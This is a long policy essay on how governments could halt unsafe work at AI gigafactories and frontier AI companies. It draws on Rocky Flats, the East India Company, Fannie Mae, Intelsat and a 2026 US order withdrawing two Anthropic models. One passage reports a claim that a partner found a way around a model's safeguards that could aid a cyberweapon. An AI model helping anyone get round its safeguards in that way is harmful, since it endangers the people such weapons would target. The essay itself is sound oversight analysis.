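If mock attacks showed that thieves could easily reach the models at a gigafactory, the decision to close it would probably have to come from outside, because the operator would lose income. A public partner may be able to end the contract, take over the site or use its votes as a shareholder, and a regulator may be able to ban the work. But a government that promotes the project, needs its output or owns part of it has reasons not to use any of these powers.

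### Four powers

| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop | What makes it hard to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | The public body that signed the contract | The whole contract, permanently | Compensation, and the loss of the service |
| Step-in right | The public body or the lenders | The operator's control of the site | Few outsiders can run the site |
| Shareholder's veto | A shareholder with enough votes, or with a reserved matter | A new decision | It doesn't reach work already under way |
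| Regulator's order | An agency with a legal power | A dangerous activity, or the whole site | The agency needs evidence and independence |

Termination is expensive. Suppose a PFI project company still owes its lenders £100 million, and its shares are worth £20 million. If the public body ends the contract by choice, it typically has to pay both sums and the subcontractors' losses. If the company has seriously broken the contract, the public body pays less, but it has to prove the breach, and the lenders usually get time to fix the problem first. This process is too slow to deal with an intruder in the network. EuroHPC JU could probably leave a gigafactory more cheaply, because it would only be giving up computing time, but the site could keep serving its commercial customers.

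A step-in right is faster. The British government's standard PFI terms let a public body take over a service temporarily if there is a serious risk to health, safety or the environment. For example, a council can send its own heating engineer into a school. Taking over a site with 75,000 chips would be much harder, because the operator's engineers know how they set up the networks and a newcomer's mistake could expose customers' models. Lenders can step in too, but they do it to protect their loan, which usually means keeping the site running.

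A shareholder's veto can only block a proposed change. The governance body of a gigafactory could use its reserved matters to refuse a sale to a foreign buyer, but not to stop unsafe work already under way. Ordering that work to stop normally takes a majority on the board, which South Korea's 29% stake is unlikely to provide.

Regulators can act fastest, but some of their powers apply to private operators and not to government bodies. A British workplace inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can ban the activity on the spot, and the ban normally stays in force during an appeal. If the workplace belongs to a government department, the inspector's notice has no legal force, because the law exempts the Crown from this kind of enforcement. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, if a large data centre company ignores an order to fix its security, national authorities can suspend its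 certificates and seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. They can't do either to a public administration.

### Rocky Flats

The American government owned the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, needed the plutonium triggers it made for nuclear weapons, and oversaw its safety. The plant made the triggers from 1952 to 1989. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, followed by Rockwell International. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the government reimbursed the contractors' costs and added a profit based on subjective ratings. It also protected them from most financial risks, which under the Price-Anderson Act included the cost of a nuclear accident.

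As owner and customer, the department could have halted production at any time. The most detailed account of why it didn't comes from Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), a group of citizens who heard evidence about the plant for two and a half years. They thought their findings more likely true than not, but no court tested most of them. The jurors alleged that:

- about 55 department employees worked at the plant in 1985, and only two of them dealt with safety and the environment, both part-time;
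- Rockwell drafted letters to regulators and reporters, which the department retyped on its own letterhead;
- from 1985 to 1989 the department refused virtually all requests by federal and state environmental regulators to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction;
- the department left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses, which ran into millions of dollars, so Rockwell could earn them most easily by concentrating on weapons.

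Like the ministry that supervised the Morandi Bridge, the department depended on the operator for information. The jurors also described a new department manager who, in his first week at the plant, signed a long application for a hazardous waste permit without reading it.

Outside regulators had little leverage over the department. Before the raid, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposed a $47,500 penalty for mishandling toxic chemicals. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste* that this was the largest civil penalty ever for a federal facility.

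### The raid and the plea

In June 1989 the FBI agent Jon Lipsky entered the plant on the pretext of briefing staff about ecoterrorism, while dozens of FBI and EPA investigators waited to search it (Young, *Fifty for 150*, 2026). They took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from the department's Albuquerque offices (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2019).

The raid did not close the plant. The department suspended plutonium work five months later, that November, and replaced Rockwell with another contractor, EG&G, in January 1990. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992), which reviewed plans to restart the plant, reported that its managers were still finding potentially significant safety problems. The plant never made weapons parts again, and the department formally ended that mission in 1993. By then the Cold War was over, so the department no longer had to choose between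 fixing the plant and getting urgently needed weapons out of it.

In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under waste and water pollution laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million. A congressional subcommittee called the deal too lenient, according to *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* in The Christian Science Monitor. The fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from running the bomb plant between 1987 and 1989. Rockwell would have earned much of that money without breaking the law, so the comparison overstates what it gained from its crimes. Still, a fine must be much larger than the gain to deter a company that expects to escape detection.

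The Justice Department denied going easy on Rockwell. Prosecutors believed they couldn't prove the most serious allegations, such as the secret burning of waste in an incinerator, partly because few employees cooperated. They also said that none of the admitted violations had put people outside the plant in imminent danger. A former Justice Department lawyer argued in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* that the department's critics had not examined the evidence even-handedly.

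Prosecutors had evidence of violations against workers' health and safety, but they faced a legal obstacle because Congress had exempted the Department of Energy from oversight by the national workplace safety regulator. The department was supposed to write its own rules and had not properly done so. The settlement also ended the chance to charge individual Rockwell employees, and possibly department officials. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that Rockwell could recover from taxpayers its legal costs for the criminal charges it had successfully defended against, according to ELR's *Abraham v. Rockwell Int'l Corp* (2003).

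### A board that can only advise

Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, the year before the raid, as an outside overseer for the weapons sites. It is the only federal agency that independently checks whether the Department of Energy protects the public at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Board's mission is to give the energy secretary analysis, advice and recommendations.

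The secretary has to answer the board's recommendations publicly but can reject them. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat, it can also write to the president. The board can't fine a contractor or close a building, so its influence depends on what it can find out and whether anyone in power listens.

In May 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to the department's contractors and information. At a public hearing that year, officials said they would preserve the board's access, but its members were not convinced, Defense Daily reported in *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access in 2019, and the department replaced the order in June 2020. Four months later, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the 2018 order had contained restrictions that were not in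 the law. Some concerns remained under the new order, and GAO urged the department and the board to put an agreement in writing.

The board was also short of members by September 2025, ExchangeMonitor reported in *DNFSB makes agency fixes, but needs members, GAO finds* (2025). A government can weaken an overseer by leaving its seats empty, even if it doesn't change the overseer's powers.

### Private operation or self-regulation?

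Rockwell's contract made things worse by rewarding weapons production, and Rockwell controlled most of what the department knew. Public employees might have hidden less, since they would have had no company bonus to protect.

Other evidence points to self-regulation as the main cause. The grand jury alleged that violations continued after EG&G replaced Rockwell, and they had begun before Rockwell took over. In 1959, under Dow, drums were leaking radioactive waste onto open ground, and according to the department's history nobody admitted it until 1970. Britain's Windscale site, which a public authority ran itself, had a serious reactor fire in 1957, so removing the private contractor doesn't remove the danger.

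The strongest comparison is with American commercial reactors, which private companies mostly own. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress decided that one agency shouldn't do both and gave regulation of commercial reactors to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The side that promoted nuclear power kept the weapons plants and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. Its owners were private companies, as Rockwell was, but the NRC didn't need the electricity they produced.

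A weapons plant isn't perfectly comparable to a power station, because it has more secrets and the government can't buy plutonium triggers elsewhere. But Congress acted on similar reasoning in 1992, when it let states and the EPA fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law.

The later cleanup of Rocky Flats also suggests that private operation can work under different conditions. The department hired Kaiser-Hill in 1995 to clean up the site and tied 85% of the company's fee to measurable results, while the EPA and the state of Colorado supervised the work. The department had estimated that the cleanup would take 65 years and cost more than $36 billion. Kaiser-Hill finished it in 2005 under a contract with a target cost of nearly $4 billion. Some campaigners believe the authorities declared the site safe too early, so the cleanup's speed and price aren't enough to judge it by.

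The Genesis Mission repeats part of the old arrangement, because the Department of Energy again both uses the technology and oversees it. No outside body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the department to stop a dangerous AI project at a national laboratory.

### Reactors for AI data centres

The American government may also be bringing back the conflict between promoter and regulator in nuclear power itself. Data centres need so much electricity that AI companies want new reactors, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A separate order directed the Department of Energy to approve privately funded reactors on its own sites, including reactors that power AI data centres. The department would then be authorising the power supply for data centres it wants built.

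Guerra and Khlaaf, two specialists in the safety of critical systems, criticised this approach in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). They argue that treating AI as a race against other countries distorts cost-benefit analysis and could lead regulators to accept more public exposure to radiation. They also object that AI developers are investing in the nuclear companies that would supply their electricity. A developer that needs the electricity and owns part of the reactor company has two reasons to oppose a shutdown.

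The institute's later summary, *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, adds that nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years and can't safely match the pace of AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) argues that communities won't accept reactors if they carry all the risk and see little of the economic benefit.

Supporters of faster licensing reply that delay has costs too. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes a small-reactor project whose expected power price rose from roughly $60 to $90 per megawatt-hour while it waited for federal approval. Customers withdrew, and the project collapsed in 2023, the year the NRC's approval took effect. The increase would have added about $26 million a year to the power bill of a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts. However, Reason also attributes the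 increase to inflation and financing costs, so the case doesn't show how much a quicker decision would have saved.

The two sides disagree less about the power to stop a project than it seems. A regulator can decide quickly and still refuse, and the NRC can close a commercial reactor after licensing it. A deadline becomes dangerous if the agency lacks the staff to finish its checks in time, or if officials expect trouble for refusing. Moving the decision to the Department of Energy is a more serious change than setting a deadline, because it would remove independent regulation, the kind of oversight Rocky Flats lacked.

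### Withdrawing a model without owning the company

On 12 June 2026 the US government, which owned no part of Anthropic, made the company withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026).

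The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find.

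The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The letters don't require public comment or agreement from the other departments that review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress there had been no such review in this case. He also said that the government makes its own assessments of the most advanced models.

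The order's legal basis is uncertain. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but Fable's users receive answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered people from every foreign country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

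Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that some US companies regained access to Mythos on 26 June. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The order probably influenced other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

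The power to act this quickly would have been useful at Rocky Flats, but a government can also misuse it. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Critics in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected retaliation. Even Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants any such order to be public and open to challenge in court.

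The order also applied only to access by foreigners, so it would not clearly have stopped an American team from training a dangerous model in the United States. And the department that sent it runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the industry.

### The European Commission's two jobs

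Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission also promotes the gigafactories. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, belongs to the same directorate-general that develops the EU's policy on supercomputers and AI computing centres.

Suppose a European start-up trained a model at a gigafactory and the AI Office came to believe the model could help someone make a weapon. A recall could ruin the start-up, one of the site's best-known customers, and embarrass the officials who had presented the gigafactories as Europe's way to catch up. The EU would face little financial pressure to avoid a recall, because it would still have its computing time if the start-up failed, and the site would have to find another customer.

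The Commission also faces more outside checks than the Department of Energy did in the 1980s. Independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. But the office doesn't have to act on an alert. A developer's lawsuit can only correct a decision that was too harsh, and nobody is sure to sue if the office does too little.

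The European Commission's powers mainly concern models on the market. National authorities would be responsible for stopping unsafe work at a gigafactory, which their own governments may be funding. This conflict of interest is more direct in South Korea, where the ministry that set up the national centre also enforces the AI Basic Act.

### Government shares in AI companies

American politicians from both parties have proposed that the government own part of the AI companies. President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both expressed interest, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a reported proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading developers to give public funds 5% of their shares. A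 few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

Supporters argue that a public stake would give citizens part of the profits and make companies easier to trust. It might also involve the government in company decisions, so that it could learn about risks before the public did. But a 5% shareholder doesn't get much information automatically. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, it can ask to inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but its votes alone can't appoint a director. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters.

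Opponents of public stakes worry that a government would be reluctant to punish a company it partly owned. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, reports that OpenAI offered the stake partly to ease political pressure over the risks of its models. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports limited public stakes but warns that companies could use them to win political leniency.

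The government's direct financial conflict of interest would be fairly small. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. A stop order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion, about 0.1% of what it collects in a year. The political conflict could be larger, especially if the fund paid dividends to voters. A government can also have a conflict without owning shares. At Rocky Flats, the department wanted the weapons but had no stake in Rockwell.

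An investor may also raise concerns despite having money at stake. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, was reportedly the partner that warned the government about Fable. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Amazon develops its own models, so it may also have had commercial reasons to speak up.

A government can also use a veto to protect production rather than safety. In 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration reportedly threatened to use this power. A government with a similar veto over a computing centre could use it to keep an unsafe site open as easily as to close it.

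Kalash proposes putting the government's shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes and no say over what the models do. The ministries that regulate or buy AI would not control the fund, and the company would get no protection from safety or liability rules. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the government's say in the company's decisions. A government could still use such a fund to earn income from AI, but to stop unsafe work it would need a power that doesn't depend on owning shares.

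## What happened when states chartered companies to act for them

A government can have power over a chartered company without owning shares in it, because it can later change or revoke the privileges it granted. Britain's East India Company received its charter in 1600 and ruled much of India until 1858. Parliament tried a series of controls on the company during its last 85 years in power.

### Privileges, loans and taxes

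Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia. The state received customs duties and loans from this monopoly, so it had reason to protect the Company. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the law on the subject, charters of the 1690s could be ended with three years' notice if they proved unprofitable to the realm. This condition did not cover the treatment of people in Asia. In 1698 the Company offered the government a loan of £700,000 to keep its monopoly. A rival group offered £2 million and won the trade, and the two companies had merged by 1709.

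The Company then became a government itself. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that military victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 gave the Company control of the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. From 1767 it paid the British government £400,000 a year, so the Treasury also gained from taxing Bengal.

Almost everything Parliament knew about this came from the Company. A letter from India took about six months to reach London, and the directors received it first. Bowen (2009) adds in *The policy-makers* that most politicians of the 1760s were poorly equipped to judge Indian affairs, which had rarely come up in Parliament before.

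### The famine and the bailout

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and by the summer of 1770 people were starving in huge numbers. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that a third of the population had died, perhaps 10 million people. Some modern historians put the toll far lower, though still above a million. The East India Company went on collecting taxes, and Hastings reported that it collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the rains failed.

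A warning sent in October 1769 would have reached London around April 1770, and an order to suspend taxes would have arrived in Bengal around October 1770, after the worst months. Even careful directors couldn't have managed the famine from London. They also had little reason to look closely, because they watched revenue, which stayed high. A computing contract that reports only uptime likewise gives officials little reason to look for safety problems.

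Many MPs who could have questioned the East India Company in Parliament had a financial stake in it. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* cites the historian William Dalrymple's figure that about 40% of MPs, or roughly 220 of the 558 at the time, owned shares. In 1773 the Commons found that Robert Clive, an MP and the victor of Plassey, had taken £234,000 in Bengal, but then recorded that he had done his country great service.

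Shareholders sometimes asked better questions than MPs did. In 1771 and 1772 a group of directors speculated improperly in the Company's shares. *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 1991) describes how a few well-informed shareholders exposed them through persistent questions at the Company's general meetings. The scandal ruined the chairman. But these shareholders were protecting their investment, as lenders to a project company do. The famine had not cut their dividend, which rose to 12.5% in 1771.

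In June 1772 a London bank failed and credit dried up across Europe. The East India Company could no longer pay its debts to the Bank of England and the government, and asked for help. Letting it fail would have left Bengal without an administration and the Treasury without its yearly payment. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and demanded reform in return.

### The Regulating Act

A House of Commons Committee of Secrecy had by then been through the Company's books and accounts. The reform that followed dealt with appointments, records and courts. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, which prints the 1773 bill with its amendments, contains these main terms:

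1. Parliament named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal for five years. Only the king could remove them early, and only if the directors asked him to.
2. The governor-general and council could stop the Company's other two governments in India, at Madras and Bombay, from starting wars.
3. The directors had to give ministers copies of letters from India about taxes, government and the army within 14 days of receiving them.
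4. A new Supreme Court in Calcutta could hear complaints against British subjects and the Company's employees.

Each term left a gap. Ministers could read the letters, but the Act gave them no power to change the orders the directors sent back. The court couldn't try the governor-general or the councillors for any offence in India short of treason or felony, although they had the most power to do harm. The council decided by majority, and for two years three of its members routinely outvoted Hastings, the first governor-general, so it was hard to say who was responsible for its decisions.

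The Act also made it dangerous to complain. In 1775 an Indian official, Nandakumar, accused Hastings of taking bribes. Within months the new court convicted Nandakumar of an old forgery, and the authorities hanged him. Historians disagree about whether Hastings had any part in this, but the hanging gave other witnesses a reason to stay silent.

Parliament weakened the shareholders too. It raised the amount of stock a shareholder needed to vote in the Company's ballots from £500 to £1,000, to stop speculators from buying elections. This also took the vote from smaller shareholders, although shareholders had recently caught misconduct by the directors when the government hadn't.

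### The Board of Control

In 1784 the prime minister, William Pitt, put the directors of the East India Company under a Board of Control made up of six government appointees. The Board could rewrite the directors' despatches to India and send secret orders through a committee of no more than three directors. But Pitt left most appointments with the Company, because a minister who could hand out hundreds of well-paid jobs could buy votes in Parliament.

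Leaving appointments to the East India Company kept ministers from using Indian jobs as bribes, but it meant the Company chose the people who carried out the government's policy. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, found that the directors appointed about 40 civil servants, 240 officer cadets and 30 surgeons a year between 1793 and 1812. The directors also practically chose each other, since shareholders challenged their annual list of recommended candidates only three times in 50 years, without success. A director served about 12 years on lesser committees before joining the one that dealt with politics, and by then anything he had learned in India was probably out of date.

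A dispute in the 1830s shows how much power the Board had gained. William Palmer & Co., a private firm, had lent money at 18% interest to the Nizam of Hyderabad, an Indian ruler allied to the Company, and wanted help collecting what he still owed. The directors drafted a cautious despatch of 37 paragraphs. Charles Grant, the Board's president, deleted 33 of them and added ten, so that the Nizam would have to accept a settlement under British supervision. When the directors withdrew the despatch, Grant obtained a court order forcing them to send it.

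Grant also wanted to press the ruler of Oudh to repay two bankers who had lent money there in 1794. With forty years' interest, their claim came to more than £1 million, and an MP was their agent. Almost all the directors objected that the Company would end up collecting private debts in every allied state, and many were ready to go to prison rather than sign. Grant went to court again, but then halted the case. Philips suggests that he was probably hoping for the directors' support, either to become governor-general himself or to make his brother governor of Bombay. Grant may therefore have backed down because he wanted a favour from the company he regulated.

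In the Oudh dispute the private side probably acted more responsibly than the state, so state control over a partner doesn't guarantee a better decision. The public also couldn't tell who had made the decision, because the Board's officials swore an oath of secrecy and its orders went out in the directors' name. Philips concluded that even Parliament seemed unaware of how completely the Board by then ruled the Company.

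### Renewing the charter

Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for 20 years at a time, in 1793, 1813 and 1833. The *East India Company Act 1793* let Parliament end the Company's privileges after the 20 years on three years' notice. The deadline forced the Company and its supervisors to explain their conduct. Henry Dundas, a minister, planned to publish the Company's trade and revenue figures before the 1793 renewal so that MPs could judge for themselves, according to *Asia Economy 1793*, houghton.hk's digest of newspapers from the period.

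Refusing to renew the charter was a weak threat, because the government had nobody else who could run British India. Parliament instead took away the Company's privileges one at a time. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. In 1853 Parliament took away its right to hand out civil service jobs and extended the Company's rule without a fixed term.

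Renewal worked best for people who could lobby in London. British merchants pressed hard for a share of the trade in 1813 and got it. Indian taxpayers had no vote, and the 1833 settlement made them pay the shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year. Reviews were also too far apart. An official who took up his post in 1794 could have worked for 19 years before the next review.

MPs with a stake in the East India Company voted on its future. In 1831 The Spectator's *Parliamentary Influence of the East India Company* counted ten of the Company's directors in the Commons, along with 51 shareholders and others connected to it. Each director was paid only £300 a year, but the article valued the jobs the directors could together give out at £250,000 a year. It also warned against assuming that this interest outweighed all others, since many of these MPs had conflicting interests.

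EuroHPC JU's decision on whether to pay for expanding the EU's gigafactories will be something like a charter renewal, and EuroHPC JU should be able to refuse more easily than Parliament could.

### The end of Company rule

Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, a year after a rebellion across northern India began. The Crown took over its territory and army, and a single minister, the secretary of state for India, replaced both the directors and the Board. He had to present accounts to Parliament every year. The Company closed in 1874.

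This was direct public delivery, and it made clear which minister to blame, but it didn't prevent another disaster. A famine in southern and western India between 1876 and 1878 killed more than five million people while merchants kept exporting grain. The minister was accountable to British voters rather than to the Indians who were starving.

The table follows the five questions through these changes.

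| Question | Before 1773 | From 1773 | From 1784 | From 1858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard? | The Company | The Company, within limits set by Parliament | The Board of Control, through the directors | The secretary of state |
| Who inspected? | The directors, with occasional inquiries by MPs | Ministers, by reading copies of letters | The Board, by reading and correcting the correspondence | The secretary of state |
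| Who paid for harm? | Mostly people in Bengal | The same, with a British loan to save the Company | Indian taxpayers, who also paid the dividend from 1833 | Indian taxpayers |
| Who could see the record? | The directors | Directors and ministers | The same, with more for MPs at each renewal | The secretary of state, with yearly accounts for MPs |
| Who could order a stop? | Parliament, by passing a law | The king, at the directors' request | The Board | The secretary of state |

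### The Jameson Raid

A charter may also help a government avoid blame. In 1889 Britain chartered the British South Africa Company, led by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, to colonise and govern land north of the Boer republic of Transvaal. Britain gained territory without paying to run it. Two dukes joined the board to reassure the public.

In December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the company's chief administrator, led about 500 men, mostly company police, into the Transvaal. He hoped to join an uprising by foreign workers in Johannesburg, but it never happened, and he surrendered within days. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, condemned the raid as soon as he heard it had started. But a few weeks earlier his office had transferred to the company the strip of border land where Jameson gathered his men.

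A committee of MPs investigated in 1897. Rhodes's solicitor refused to hand over some of the telegrams about the plot, and the MPs did not force him to. They condemned Rhodes and cleared Chamberlain. Many historians now think that Chamberlain knew about the planned uprising and the men waiting on the border, though they disagree about how much more he knew.

The government's denial therefore succeeded at home, partly because the evidence was in private hands, but the Transvaal's leaders didn't believe it, and the raid helped to cause the war that broke out in 1899. The company faced limited consequences. It kept its charter, under closer supervision, and governed until the 1920s. Rhodes resigned from its board but returned within two years. Jameson went to prison for a few months and later became prime minister of the Cape Colony. People who had no part in the plot suffered most. The raid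 had left the company's territory with few police, and the Ndebele rose against its rule in March 1896. Thousands of Africans and several hundred settlers died in the fighting that followed.

A government could use an AI company in a similar way, for example by quietly encouraging it to test a hacking model on another country's networks. If the test went wrong, the messages that could reveal the government's role might be on the company's servers.

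### Without an army or slow mail

The comparison with AI has clear limits. The East India Company conquered provinces and taxed their people, and its army had more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak, twice as many as Britain's own. No operator of a computing centre can do the same, and Dalrymple, who compares the Company with today's technology firms, acknowledges that they have no armies. Governments also can no longer blame distance for not knowing what an operator is doing, because an inspector can reach any gigafactory within a day and copy its logs in minutes.

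Three features of the Company's history could still recur. The first is dependence, since a government that moves its hospitals and tax offices onto one company's machines would find it hard to switch them off. The second is the operator's knowledge, since its engineers will understand their site better than any official, even if the logs arrive quickly. The third is political shareholders, which the United States may create if it takes stakes in AI developers.

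The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) focuses on the third. It accepts that AI firms hold no territory, but argues that managers try to please both shareholders and regulators, so a government that is both will influence them even if it promises to stay passive. The institute campaigns for free markets and opposes state ownership in general. The paper is also more about favouritism than safety.

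### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

These three features caused trouble in a modern democracy with fast communications. Congress turned Fannie Mae, an American government agency founded in 1938, into a shareholder-owned company in 1968, and chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors, which makes mortgages cheaper. Congress exempted both companies from state and local income taxes and gave each a $2.25 billion credit line at the Treasury. Investors assumed that the government would rescue the companies and lent to them cheaply, although by law the government didn't guarantee the companies' debts.

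From 1992 they had a regulator of their own, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. It was weaker than a bank regulator in several ways:

- Congress approved its budget every year, even though the two companies paid for it, so they could lobby to limit it.
- The law fixed low minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.
- It could take temporary control of a failing company but couldn't wind it up.

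The companies had to hold minimum capital of 0.45% against mortgages they had guaranteed and sold to investors. This created a judgment-proof problem at the scale of a national housing market, because losses of 0.5% on $1 trillion of guarantees would have been $5 billion, more than the $4.5 billion of capital required.

The regulator missed serious accounting errors that Freddie Mac itself disclosed in 2003, but it later found misstatements in Fannie Mae's books that led to a $400 million penalty in 2006. The companies spent more than $160 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, and Congress did not create a stronger regulator until July 2008. Less than six weeks later, the new agency took control of both companies. The Treasury put in about $190 billion to keep them running and has since received more than that in dividends.

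The charter was not the only cause. Banks without such a charter made many of the worst loans, and the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed defaulted less often than those behind the banks' own securities. Purely private finance was no safer, but the charter made a government rescue almost certain and the regulator's job politically harder. A regulator set up for one or two national AI companies could have the same difficulty, because those companies would have a strong incentive to influence its budget.

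### Comsat and Intelsat

A chartered company worked better in American satellite policy. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, tells its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and similar firms chose six of its 15 directors, other shareholders chose six, and the president appointed three.

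Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the satellites, began in 1964. Comsat managed the system and cast the American votes, so it helped supervise its own work. Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. The most important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans had to win over some European members. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it.

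Intelsat's other members accepted American control because the first agreement was temporary. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and Comsat handed over management by 1979. The new agreement was a form of charter renewal that removed a private manager without closing the system. It worked partly because everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink, which strengthened the other members' position. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

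Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years, but its history provides little evidence about safety. The main risk of a failed satellite was interrupted telephone calls, so Intelsat's members never had to stop a dangerous activity that the largest shareholder wanted to continue.

### Building AI through a chartered company

Several groups now propose joint companies or projects for governments that can't afford to compete in AI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the technology. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that such countries could specialise in reliable AI, and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) argues for a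 partnership on safety grounds, after European organisations gained access to an advanced cybersecurity model in June 2026 and lost it the same month.

France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a non-profit, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in early 2026. Before the launch, the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* listed governance and security among the choices that the non-profit's founders still had to get right.

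The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is labeled a work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Nine founding countries would own the project, which would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the AI. Members would need the project's approval for any large training run of their own. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15%, countries that follow the rules 10%, and later investors up to 23%.

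The safety policy and major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52%, would need almost 15 more percentage points. But companies could buy shares without votes. If they bought the whole 23% this way and those shares didn't count in the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty attached to it omits that condition.

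The summary also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought proposes the switches to stop the United States from seizing the project, but leaders could also use them to stop unsafe work. The switches too are missing from the draft treaty. The plan does not name an outside inspector for the project itself.

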